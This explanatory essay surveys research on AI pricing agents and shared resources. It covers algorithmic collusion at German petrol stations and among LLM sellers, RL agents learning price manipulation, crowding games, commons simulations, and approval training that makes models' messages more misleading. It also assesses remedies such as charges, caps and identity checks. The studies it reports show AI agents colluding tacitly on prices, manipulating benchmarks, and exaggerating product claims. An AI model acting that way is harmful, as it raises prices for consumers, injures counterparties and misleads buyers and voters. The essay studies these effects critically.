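The best evidence from a real market is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available to the stations in 2017, but no public record shows which of them bought it, so the researchers looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly in at least two ways within four weeks, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to rivals. About a fifth of stations fitted this description, most of them from the summer of 2017.

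Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. To deal with this, the study used brand-wide adoption to predict whether each station would adopt. It found that adoption raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted.

Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the authors, report in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption raised margins by about 15% overall, and by almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where every station adopted. The widely quoted figure of 28% comes from the earlier working paper by Assad and her co-authors and covers only two-station markets. Margins are a small part of the pump price. If a station keeps 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase in its margin costs drivers about 3 cents a litre.

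Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. This fits the two-station example well, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred which stations had the software and could not see how it worked.

### Sellers that use language models

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation or retaliation. In one version of the instructions, they added that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they added that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both versions. Profits came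 close to a monopolist's with the first, even though its added instruction sounds like ordinary prudence.

To test why prices stayed high, the researchers replaced some of the notes that the models left themselves between periods. When the replacement was a sentence about avoiding a price war, the model's next price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. Prices therefore probably stayed high partly because the models were avoiding a price war, though they seldom mentioned one explicitly.

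In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79, and the sellers made about 43% of the possible extra profit. Language models can also avoid competing by means other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), sellers of two products divided the markets between them without being told to.

The newest results come from *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which used the cheapest model from each of four providers. The four sellers in a market either all used the same model, split evenly between two models, or each used a different model. This gave 11 line-ups, and each ran 20 times, for 200 periods each time. About 2% of potential customers would buy nothing at the competitive price of 1.33, and about 24% would buy nothing at the monopoly price of 2.05.

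| Four sellers | Average price | Share of possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek Flash | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT sellers charged the most and did worst, because their prices usually drifted so high that customers left. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and tended to settle highest, but in mixed markets they made less than the Claude and DeepSeek sellers, which charged slightly less and took more customers. The seller that raises the price may therefore gain less than those that follow.

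### A $23 million textbook

Very high prices do not prove collusion. In April 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that the two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 textbook, were listed on Amazon for more than a million dollars each. He watched the prices for several days and worked out the pattern. Once a day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other then raised its own to about 1.27 times that new price.

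Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, which would take a $100 book past $23 million in 52 days. The more expensive copy reached $23,698,655.93 before somebody intervened. Both pricing rules were modest. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its only rival. Eisen guessed that the second didn't own a copy and planned to buy the first seller's if an order came in, so it needed a markup.

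Neither program learned anything or punished its rival, and neither owner gained from a price that no one would pay. Under rules like these, prices rise whenever the product of the two multipliers is greater than one. A third seller who set a price from the book's actual cost would have stopped the spiral if the other two followed the cheapest offer. The GPT sellers in Lee's experiment may have had a similar problem. Their notes contained no calculation of profit, only a plan to stay close to their rivals, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

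### Learning to distort a market

A program given only a profit goal can also learn to manipulate a market. Many financial contracts pay out according to a *benchmark*, a published figure such as the average price of a day's trades. In 2023 Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Michael Wellman trained a trading program to make a profit in a simulated market where it held contracts tied to a benchmark. The program learned to move the benchmark in its own favour. This reduced its trading profit, but its contracts more than made up the difference, at the expense of whoever held the other side.

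Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether a learning agent needs a model of the market to find profitable ways to manipulate prices. They compared it with a conventional method that was given the correct model but had to estimate its details from noisy data. When volatility was moderate, the agent succeeded without the model, even with quite limited training data. The researchers had first established that their simulated market allowed profitable manipulation, which a given real market may not.

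A single trader's ability to manipulate a market depends on its size, since an agent placing small orders in a busy market can hardly move the price. Many small agents are therefore unlikely to manipulate prices this way unless they have similar contracts and trade alike.

Several traders can also gain together. In a study revised in 2025, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated speculators who know something about an asset's value and use Q-learning to decide how much to trade. If the speculators compete hard, their orders quickly reveal what they know and the profit disappears. They learned to trade more cautiously, which kept their profits above the competitive level. Prices then contained less information, and the market could become less liquid.

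Dou and his co-authors found two routes to this result. In one, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading, as the simulated sellers punished price cuts. This worked only when prices were not very efficient and there was little random trading to obscure what the other programs were doing. In the other, which they called "artificial stupidity", the programs learned to avoid aggressive trading after unlucky losses, much like the hot stove effect. If every program learns with the same bias, they all trade cautiously and profit. This second route also worked in noisier and more efficient markets.

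### How well the objections hold up

Critics of the first simulations pointed out that the programs took far too long to learn. Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods on average in a typical setting, or eight years if the sellers changed prices every five minutes. This objection largely does not apply to language models, because they are already trained. Most of Lee's markets that settled did so within about 30 periods.

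A second objection is that the programs were identical. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that programs collude only if their designers choose matching settings, which would amount to an explicit agreement. The language-model results count against this as a general claim. Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different instructions and still got high prices. Across all of Lee's markets, mixed groups earned 31% of the possible extra profit and same-model groups 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with one of each model earned much less, but that result is uncertain after allowing for the number of comparisons.

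Similar software may still make collusion easier. When Calvano and colleagues paired their trained programs with new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, though it recovered much faster than it had first developed. Harrington (2024) notes that many German petrol stations used software from one company, a2i Systems. The petrol study can't show whether stations in the same market used the same program, so it doesn't settle how much similarity matters.

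Researchers have only partly answered the objection that the markets were too simple. Random changes in demand and differences in costs reduced the extra profit in the simulations but did not eliminate it. A more realistic market can also change who benefits. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) studies sellers who also bid for a sponsored place in a shop's listings. Competition for ads raises prices, so sellers who collude on both prices and ad bids can charge less than if they competed. On the other hand, Fish and colleagues point to an experiment by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents. The models in that experiment could talk to each other, and they used this to collude.

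### Whether a crowd of sellers breaks the pattern

Adding sellers makes a price cut more tempting. Suppose N equal stations share a market, and one that undercuts the rest gets every customer for a day. The others then start a price war that wipes out everyone's profit. The station that undercut them earned N days' normal profit in one day, so the price war has to last more than N − 1 days for the cut to lose money overall. That is more than one day with two stations and more than 27 years with 10,000.

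A small seller may also escape punishment altogether. If one of 10,000 sellers cuts its price to get one more sale a day, none of the others will notice. The others can do the same, and the price falls towards cost. Each agent ignores its effect on the others, as the email senders do, but here the buyers benefit.

The experiments with few sellers broadly support this reasoning, though collusion persists with more sellers than some critics expected. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, the extra profit fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. With three sellers and more experimentation, it was about 75%. Early experiments with people almost never found tacit collusion among four or more sellers, but Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers managed it easily, so having four sellers is clearly not enough to rule it out. In Matthias Hettich's 2021 simulations, which used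 a faster learning method, collusion disappeared as the number of sellers approached ten.

Collusion that relies on punishment therefore probably doesn't extend to thousands of sellers in one market, but high prices that come from shared habits might. After the first 30 periods, Lee's Claude and Gemini sellers cut their prices after only about a fifth of new undercuts, so fear of immediate retaliation was not all that kept prices up. A large group of such agents could leave an easy profit for any seller willing to undercut them. Two DeepSeek sellers reduced the extra profit in a market with two Claude sellers to 33%, but with two Gemini sellers it was still 73%.

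Thousands of sellers can also behave like a few if they all take their prices from the same service. Clark and Ershov mention more than 20 American lawsuits from 2022 and 2023 over RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents. The plaintiffs claimed that it let landlords coordinate on higher rents. If so, they did it through shared software, which is different from separate programs learning to keep prices high.

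A large population of sellers can also be divided among many small markets. Suppose a country has 5,000 towns with two petrol stations each, and every station sells three million litres a year. There are 10,000 sellers, but each has only one rival to watch. If their pricing programs learn to charge three cents a litre more, a driver pays an extra $1.50 for a 50-litre tank and may not notice, but drivers together pay an extra $900 million a year.

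## Whether more capable or more restrained agents reduce the harm

Many of the agents described were simple programs or ran on cheap models, so better ones might do less harm. A smart agent could predict crowding and avoid it, a varied population could spread out its choices, and a well-behaved agent could take less than its share. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that capability alone will help. They argue that the better an agent exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason those people have to change their behaviour. In their imagined example, three booking systems reserve restaurant tables that nobody will use, and the restaurants respond by overbooking. Hundreds of people can't get a meal while tables stand empty, although each system does what its designers wanted.

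### The El Farol bar problem

In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a puzzle based on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. A hundred people each decide whether to go on a certain night. Those who go enjoy it if fewer than 60 turn up, and otherwise wish they had stayed at home. They can't consult each other and know only how many came in earlier weeks.

Suppose people who want to avoid a crowded bar all use the same method to forecast attendance. If it predicts 40 people, everyone goes and the bar is packed. If it predicts 80, nobody goes. Any forecast that everyone believes will be wrong, so a better method doesn't help if they all adopt it.

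They would do better to choose at random. If each person tosses a coin, about 50 people come on average, and the bar is too full on only about 3% of nights. But nobody has a reason to keep using the coin, since someone who always went would have a good time almost every night. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) recount that in later models, simple agents with different strategies kept attendance near capacity, while in experiments with real people, attendance tended to swing between too high and too low.

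### Seven small models

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) ran a similar game with seven agents built on small, old language models, the largest with 410 million parameters. They competed for a resource, such as car chargers, that could serve between one and six of them at once. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. If the resource could serve all that tried, they won and the others lost. Otherwise, it overloaded and only those that had held back won. Johnson ran each version with varied models 20 times for 500 rounds, and calculated the results of the simpler versions mathematically.

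Each model predicted demand from the numbers in recent rounds. Each agent also had a disposition, a separate setting that determined how far it followed the prediction or did the opposite. In some versions the agents adjusted their dispositions as they won or lost, and in the most elaborate version they also formed groups with agents of similar disposition.

Varied models that learned overloaded the resource more often than the simplest agents did when it could serve fewer than about half of the agents, and less often when it could serve more than half. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars should give them identical, cheap software if it has two chargers, and invest in varied models that learn if it has five.

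The simplest agents had a large advantage, however. They were weighted coins, and Johnson set the weights to match the capacity, which the language models didn't know. With one place for seven agents, each had a one-in-seven chance of trying for it, which overloads the system in about 26% of rounds. Among agents that learned, identical ones overloaded a scarce resource more than varied ones.

The dividing line at half the population also results largely from the design. The agents' dispositions started out evenly spread between always following the prediction and always doing the opposite. If every model predicts a 10% chance of finding room, the most obedient agent tries 10% of the time and the most contrary one 90%, so the group average is 50%. The average is the same if the models predict an 80% chance. About three or four agents therefore tried in a typical round, which is too many for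 two chargers but few enough for five.

The agents that formed groups usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent on its own, which kept all seven from trying at once. In a larger test with 15 agents, grouping reduced overload by about 12 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them, and increased it by about 9 points when there was room for 67%.

With one place, the grouped agents overloaded the system in 91.5% of rounds, while the favoured agents, which mostly followed their models' predictions, won 84.2% of their rounds. An agent could win by getting access in at most 8.5% of rounds, so about nine-tenths or more of their wins came from staying away from an overloaded system. Johnson presents this result as individuals profiting from collective failure, but a car using the favoured agents' strategy would hardly ever charge its battery, and an agent that never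 tried to get access would have won about as often.

### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson had groups of three or four commercial models play the game, and these models did know the capacity and the number of players. With four agents and two places, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded it in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by flipping a coin, the rate would have been 31.25%.

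The coins are a demanding standard because they serve the group, while the models were told to win as many rounds as possible. If four independent players each did the best they could for themselves, each would try about 65% of the time, and together they would overload the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players would, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

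Size may not be the reason. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their 43 runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness. Personality had a much bigger effect than size. In groups of three larger models with one place available, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. But agents can be too cautious. Across all the runs, about a quarter of the agents seldom tried for a place, and their longest wait for one averaged more than 70 rounds.

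The overload rates from both studies are a poor guide to real services, which usually have queues, reservations or prices. A driver who finds the chargers full, for example, can wait. Real populations can also be much larger, which makes random choice safer. A thousand independent agents that each try 46% of the time would use 92% of 500 places on average, and overload them about once in 200 rounds. Agents that reason alike lose most of this benefit, as with the correlated traders. Similar reasoning is probably the part of the problem that carries over best to real services, since a more capable model may give the same good answer to everyone who asks.

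### How much variety agents need

Very small differences can make agents spread out. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the model Qwen3.5-35B divide up eight targets, such as coloured balls, without communicating. If both chose the same target, neither got it. Two copies that choose at random with the same probabilities have at most a 7/8 chance of picking different targets from eight, then 5/6 from the remaining six, and so on, so their chance of finishing without a collision is at most 27%.

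The researchers gave the agents a procedure for dividing up the work and turned off the randomness in their output. When the two agents had identical instructions, they finished within the ten-step limit in fewer than 1% of trials. Naming them A0 and A1 raised this to 93%, and naming them leader and follower raised it to 100%.

Predicting the partner's choice was less reliable. Agents that tried it predicted correctly more than 90% of the time when both needed to choose the same target, but only about 30% of the time when they needed to choose different ones. For agents without any special procedure, showing them the targets in opposite orders raised their success rate from 41% to 95% when they had to choose different targets, but lowered it from 97% to zero when they had to choose the same one.

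A name or a list can therefore give agents useful variety, even if they all run the same model. But variety can't add capacity. Even if the ten thousand email programs spread their emails evenly across all the managers, each manager would still get fifty a day.

### Whether agents hold back

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models would limit what they take from a shared resource, and described it in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). *Social Priors* (2026) uses GovSim's fishery with newer agents. In the fishery, five agents share up to 100 tons of fish for 12 months. Each month they decide privately how much to catch and then discuss the results. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes ten tons a month, the stock recovers fully. If each takes 15, the 25 tons left grow to only 50, and the fish run out in the second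 month.

Most models of the time failed to make the fish last, and even the best succeeded in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues found that being able to talk was very important, and that agents also did better when reminded what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the work in a *Reproducibility Study* and give the reminder's wording, which states how much everyone can take before the stock starts to shrink.

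Newer models can still fail if they can't talk. Yuan and colleagues put five copies of Qwen3.5-35B in GovSim without communication, and the resource lasted for an average of 27% of the 12 rounds. When the agents used one of three methods to predict what the others would do, it lasted for between 16% and 47%. An agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take the resource first. A procedure that made the agents recognise the resource as something to divide raised the average to 85%, so the model could manage the resource but didn't by default.

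*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports better results in a similar game with four agents. GPT-5 and o3 made the resource last in all five of their runs, but so did the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Agents gave up little by holding back in this game. Each agent earned a point for every $3 it took, but also a quarter of a point for every dollar that anyone left behind, so taking another $3 raised its score by only a quarter of a point.

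Borah then let one agent choose last and take everything that was left. Groups of GPT-5 agents, which had done perfectly when all the agents were equals, now exhausted the resource in all five runs. Groups of the older GPT-4o still made it last every time. So the newer model was less safe here, and a model that holds back in one test may not do so when the rules change.

### Training on the audience's approval

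An agent can also lose its restraint in training. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to please an audience. Each model read descriptions of 1,024 electronic products and wrote two sales pitches per product. GPT-4o mini then played twenty customers, who each chose a pitch, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers did the same with campaign statements for simulated voters and social-media posts for simulated users.

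They then used GPT-4o to check new messages for misleading sales claims, and for figures in the statements and posts that were not in the source material. The table shows the results of the second method. A gain of 5.9 points, for example, means the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's in 55.9% of comparisons.

| Task and model | Gain in points | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
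|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's best-known result, a 6.3% rise in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, combines figures from two training methods. The method that raised Llama's sales by 6.3% raised deception by only 5.7%. The 14.0% increase is from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more per thousand. El and Zou ran the check three times, and in two of the runs the trained and untrained models had exactly the same rate.

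The headline election figures, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, combine results from two different models. The social-media figures all come from Qwen, which gained 7.5% in engagement while its disinformation rose by 188.6% and its encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell. When the researchers described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies, misleading sales claims and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

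All the agents had instructions to stay true to the product description, biography or news article. One trained model still advertised a watch case as silicone when the description didn't mention silicone, and another turned "at least 78" deaths into 80. Despite the instructions, such errors became more common in most of the tests. Since every agent had the instructions, the study can't show how many errors they prevented.

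The evidence that training on approval makes models less honest is mixed and, for sales, weak. There is better evidence that it makes them more persuasive. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Nobody asked for false claims, but this kind of training will reward a false claim if it wins a few extra customers.

### Whether competition removes restraint

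Many people expect competition to do the same thing to whole populations of agents. The argument has three steps:

1. Restrained agents earn less than unrestrained ones.
2. Owners replace the agents that earn less.
3. Restraint therefore disappears.

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated this process with 512 users, each with an assistant based on one of three recent small models. Some users told their assistants to act for the good of the group, and others told them to act selfishly. The models wrote strategies in advance, which the assistants used to play games in groups of four or 64. After each set of games, users compared their earnings with those of another user chosen at random and sometimes copied that user's choice of model and instructions. Higher earnings raised the chance of copying only slightly, from 50%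 when earnings were equal to 52.5% when the other user had earned more by a tenth of the possible range.

After 2,000 rounds of copying in groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users still wanted their assistants to act for the group, and the assistants achieved 4% to 23% of the possible benefit, depending on the game. In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users still wanted this, and the assistants achieved 57% to 91%. One game shows why group size matters. Each assistant can pay a dollar into a pot, which then doubles and is shared equally. An assistant that pays gets back 50 cents in a group of four, but only about three cents in a group of 64.

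The simulation supports the argument in the case of large, anonymous groups, but its steps are less secure elsewhere. Restrained agents don't always earn less. In the earlier message model, where each message costs a fifth of a cent, a sender who holds back one message gives up 1.8 cents of profit when the channel carries nine million a day. When it carries 99 million, the sender gives up nothing, because the average message only just covers its cost. Restraint therefore lowers a sender's profit while the channel is still worth protecting, but not once it is ruined. Owners of Wang and Saxena's trading agents would have done better if their agents had kept their shares, even when all the other agents sold.

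Repeat custom can also make restraint more profitable. Suppose an honest seller and one that exaggerates compete for 100 new customers, and the exaggerator wins 56, about the margin in El and Zou's test with people. If 80% of the honest seller's customers return after each purchase, its 44 customers make 220 purchases in total. The exaggerator's customers make more only if at least 75% of them return each time, so exaggerating loses sales overall if it puts off even a small share of the people who would have come back.

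This doesn't help with one-off sales, such as a $20 job done by an agent the buyer will never deal with again. It also does little about crowding, because a manager who may remember a firm that lied to her is unlikely to remember each of the fifty firms that took ten seconds of her morning.

Owners don't necessarily replace agents that earn less. Willis and colleagues note that their model leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching. An owner who wants one sale a month may be happy with an agent that achieves it, and may be unable to tell which agent is better. Suppose a restrained agent makes one sale a month on average and an unrestrained one makes 1.1. Sales vary so much by chance that an owner with one of each would need about 70 years of records to be reasonably sure of the difference. A platform that could compare 5,000 of each would know within a month. Selection is therefore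 more likely to come from platforms and model developers, which see the results of many agents, than from individual owners.

Even in the groups of 64, restraint became rare but did not disappear. Random changes that Willis and colleagues built into the simulation probably sustained some of it. But the harm can persist even if many agents remain restrained. Suppose some senders in the crowded channel hold back ten million of the 99 million messages. The average message then earns 0.22 cents instead of 0.2, so it is profitable again, and other senders add messages until the total is back at 99 million. The restrained senders have given up part of their share of the messages to others, and the readers are no better off.

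A rule that binds everyone avoids this problem, because other agents can't do more when one does less. Before the National Institutes of Health limited scientists to six grant applications a year, a scientist who voluntarily stopped at six would have been at a disadvantage to colleagues who sent forty. Now those colleagues have to stop at six as well.

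## Charges, limits, identity checks and market rules

The cap on grant applications limits the total as well as each scientist's share, because the number of lead scientists grows slowly. A similar cap on email would be much weaker. If each of the ten thousand sales programs may send at most five messages a day, managers could still receive 50,000 a day, and another ten thousand programs would double that. The effect of any remedy therefore depends heavily on whether it limits the total or only each agent.

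### A charge on each message

In the message model, a message in an empty channel earns 20 cents on average, and if sending costs 0.2 cents, free entry leads to 99 million messages a day. Adding a charge of 1.8 cents per message raises the cost to 2 cents and cuts volume to 9 million a day, which maximizes the senders' joint profit before the charge. Sales fall only from 9,900 to 9,000 a day. Senders still make no profit, because the charge takes the $162,000 a day they could have made by acting together. Whoever collects the money can spend it or give it back.

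This charge covers only the damage that senders do to each other. Suppose each message also takes 4.8 cents' worth of readers' time. The best volume is then one million messages a day, and the corrective charge is 9.8 cents, which is the readers' 4.8 cents plus the five cents that an extra message costs the other senders at that volume. A charge of 4.8 cents would leave three million messages a day.

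A charge affects the total number of messages because newcomers have to pay it too. It hardly affects someone who spends a dollar's worth of time on each email, but it raises an AI agent's costs fiftyfold. Modest agents can still profit if there are few of them. A thousand agents that each want one sale a day would still send about 111 messages each, and spend about $11 to make a $20 sale. They start to lose money only when there are more than 5,000 of them.

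Setting the charge is harder. In a channel with 99 million messages, one more costs the other senders only a fifth of a cent. A regulator who measured that damage and charged for it would reduce the volume to 49 million. If she measured again and raised the charge to match, the volume would fall to 33 million, and she would need many more rounds to approach her target of nine million. She would get there faster by charging for the damage a message does at the target volume, but she may have no data from a time when the channel was that quiet.

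### Postage paid in computing time

Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed charging email senders in computing time instead of money. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each message, which might take ten seconds to solve and a hundredth of a second to check. One of their examples is finding a square root in arithmetic that keeps only the remainders after division by a huge prime number. This takes about a thousand multiplications, while checking the answer takes one.

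The puzzle depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so a sender can't reuse one solution for a thousand people. Recipients could exempt their friends. For approved bulk mail, such as a conference announcement, an authority would charge a fee and use a secret shortcut to solve the puzzles with little computation. It could pass the money on to the recipients.

A puzzle that cost 1.8 cents in computing per message would also reduce the volume to nine million messages a day in the model, but it would use up $162,000 of computing a day, whereas a fee would collect that amount.

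Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, looked for a puzzle that computers would solve before sending each email, hard enough to stop spammers but easy enough for everyone else. Spammers can solve puzzles on hijacked computers without paying for them. If they controlled a million, keeping spam to 1% of ordinary email would mean limiting each computer to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take almost six minutes. The average computer sent only about 60 ordinary emails a day, but people often send email in bursts. Data from a large British internet provider showed that a puzzle this hard, which allows about 11 emails an hour, would have held up 13% of users. An easier puzzle, aimed at spammers who buy their own computers, would have held up 5%.

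Dwork later agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable, according to a post on CircleID, a site about the internet industry. The post also describes a reply by the researchers Camp and Liu, who wanted to combine puzzles with a record of each sender's behaviour. More than 95% of computers that suddenly start to send email are sending spam, so new senders could face harder puzzles than established ones. That would make hijacked home computers less useful to spammers, but it would also penalise honest new senders.

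Even when spammers don't hijack other people's computers, computing is too cheap for puzzles to deter them. Laurie and Clayton estimate that running a computer for spam costs at most a dollar a day, so a six-minute puzzle costs the sender less than half a cent. A puzzle that cost the sender 9.8 cents would take more than two hours. Puzzles have stayed in use longer on websites, as a defence against crawlers.

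### Deposits and paid delivery

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposed an "attention bond", a deposit that the recipient sets and the sender risks losing. Suppose a purchasing manager requires a 50-cent deposit from strangers, which she may keep if the email wastes her time. If she keeps a tenth of a careful supplier's deposits, the supplier pays an average of five cents per email. A careless sender who loses 95% of its deposits pays an average of 47.5 cents. A flat charge would be the same for both senders, so it can stop messages that people want and let through harmful ones from senders who can afford it. Research by Alex Thevaranjan at Syracuse University also favoured deposits over postage, because with postage recipients give no feedback on whether they wanted the message.

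A refundable deposit on each sales email can limit the total number sent, since a purchasing manager who gets too many can ask for a larger deposit. But she has a reason to keep every deposit, even for emails she liked, and if everyone does that, the deposit is just a fee. Swindlers could also set up thousands of fake purchasing managers to collect deposits from sales programs. AI agents would make it cheap to run those inboxes and answer a few emails convincingly.

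In the best-known trial of paid email, large senders paid to bypass AOL's spam filters, rather than all senders paying a charge or deposit. A company called Goodmail began delivering the paid messages in 2006, which Forrester's *Blue Security RIP* described as the debut of email postage. Yahoo joined too, and EFF later listed Comcast, Cox, Verizon and Roadrunner as new partners. But Goodmail had trouble finding customers even when it gave the service away through some partners, according to CircleID's *Goodmail shutting down* (2011). Yahoo left in early 2010, and Goodmail's head told Netimperative that he had no choice but to close the company after a planned sale fell through.

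Goodmail's fee could not have reduced the total volume of email, because senders could still send messages without paying. Marshall Van Alstyne, a co-inventor of the attention bond, told BU Today that paid access would probably reduce deceptive email but increase commercial email.

A compulsory charge would have worked better in theory, but no provider had a good reason to go first. If AOL alone had refused unpaid email, its users would have missed messages from everyone who didn't pay, while users of other providers would have noticed no difference. Spam filters gave each provider most of what it wanted without requiring anyone else to change.

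### Taxes on AI

Some recent proposals would tax AI companies for the costs they impose on others. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would have technology firms pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and the environment. Virginia's legislators have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

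Electricity is easy to tax because utilities already measure it, but a sales email that takes ten seconds of a manager's time uses very little electricity. In the model, even a tax that doubled the cost of sending each message, from 0.2 cents to 0.4 cents, would leave 49 million messages a day.

Faivre and Cen point to other difficulties with taxing AI computing. Governments would have to decide which computing counts as AI, and whether the developer, the user or the data centre should pay. Companies could move their computing to places without the tax, or pass the cost on to people the tax was meant to help. They also stress that a tax can do more than correct harmful behaviour. It can compensate people who lose out, or pay for regulators, even if it hardly changes what agents do.

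Zhang and Zhang propose a corrective tax on the volume of AI content, which is more closely tied to the harm than electricity use is. But in their model, the tax would make things worse if people were not very sensitive to clutter. The tax collector would also need to tell AI content from human work, and publishers would have a new reason to pass off AI content as human.

### Caps and the price of a new identity

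A cap on each sender is simpler than a charge because nobody has to handle money. If a thousand senders are each capped at 9,000 messages a day, they send nine million in total. But each message then makes a profit of 1.8 cents, so every sender would like a second account and outsiders would like to join. If accounts are free, the volume returns to 99 million a day.

When a new account costs money, a cap on messages per account acts as a kind of charge on each message. Suppose a platform allows each account 100 messages a day and closes it after 30 days. The account can then send 3,000 messages, so it would have to cost $54 to add 1.8 cents to the cost of each message, or $294 to add 9.8 cents. In 2009 spammers paid a tenth of a cent to have someone read the distorted letters required to open a new email account. If the account sent 100 messages a day for a week, that payment added about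 a seven-thousandth of a cent to the cost of each message.

The National Institutes of Health is in a much better position because each application needs a real lead scientist and an institution to submit it. A laboratory could put a colleague's name on its seventh application, but the number of colleagues it can use is limited.

A platform could instead cap how many messages each person receives, which limits the total directly. iLands was considering this kind of control when it looked for ways to stop several agents from contacting the same person. If each of the 1,000 managers accepted at most ten emails a day from strangers, the ten thousand programs could deliver only 10,000 emails a day in total.

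The platform would then have to choose which ten each manager gets. If it took the first ten to arrive each morning, senders would compete on speed, as trading firms do, and a manager would see the fastest offers instead of the best ones. The platform could instead hold a lottery, predict what she would want to read, or sell the places. In the message model, auctioning nine million places a day would produce a price of 1.8 cents, the same as the corrective charge.

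### Proving who is behind an agent

Caps per sender work only if the platform can tell senders apart. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to make it cheaper to verify identities, which would make some market designs practical that used to be attractive only in theory. However, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), lists agent identity standards among the current gaps. It also notes that no central authority governs the agents that meet on the open internet, so an organisation that deploys one there has to rely on shared infrastructure and collective action for many of the controls it needs.

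One option is a register that links each agent to a person or company, as a number plate links a car to its owner. An email provider could then apply one limit to all of an owner's agents, and would know whom to contact about a fault. A register alone would do nothing about the ten thousand sales programs, since each belongs to a different real firm.

Agents can also sign their requests to websites. The operator publishes a *public key*, the agent signs each request with a matching private key, and the website checks the signature. Cloudflare began to support such signatures in 2025, and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was an early user. A signature is much harder to fake than the name a crawler reports. But a scraper posing as a person can leave the signature out, because people's browsers don't sign requests either.

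To catch that scraper, the website has to check its human visitors. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and many co-authors proposed *personhood credentials*, which would let people prove that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person only one. Websites could recognise a returning visitor but could not link her activity across sites. An email provider could then limit each person to 100 messages a day, whether she or an agent wrote them.

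However, people could rent out their credentials. At $5 a month for a credential that allows 3,000 messages, renting would cost the sender an extra sixth of a cent per message, less than a tenth of the 1.8 cents needed. Owners would charge more if they risked losing their only credential, but a mistaken ban would then also be much more serious.

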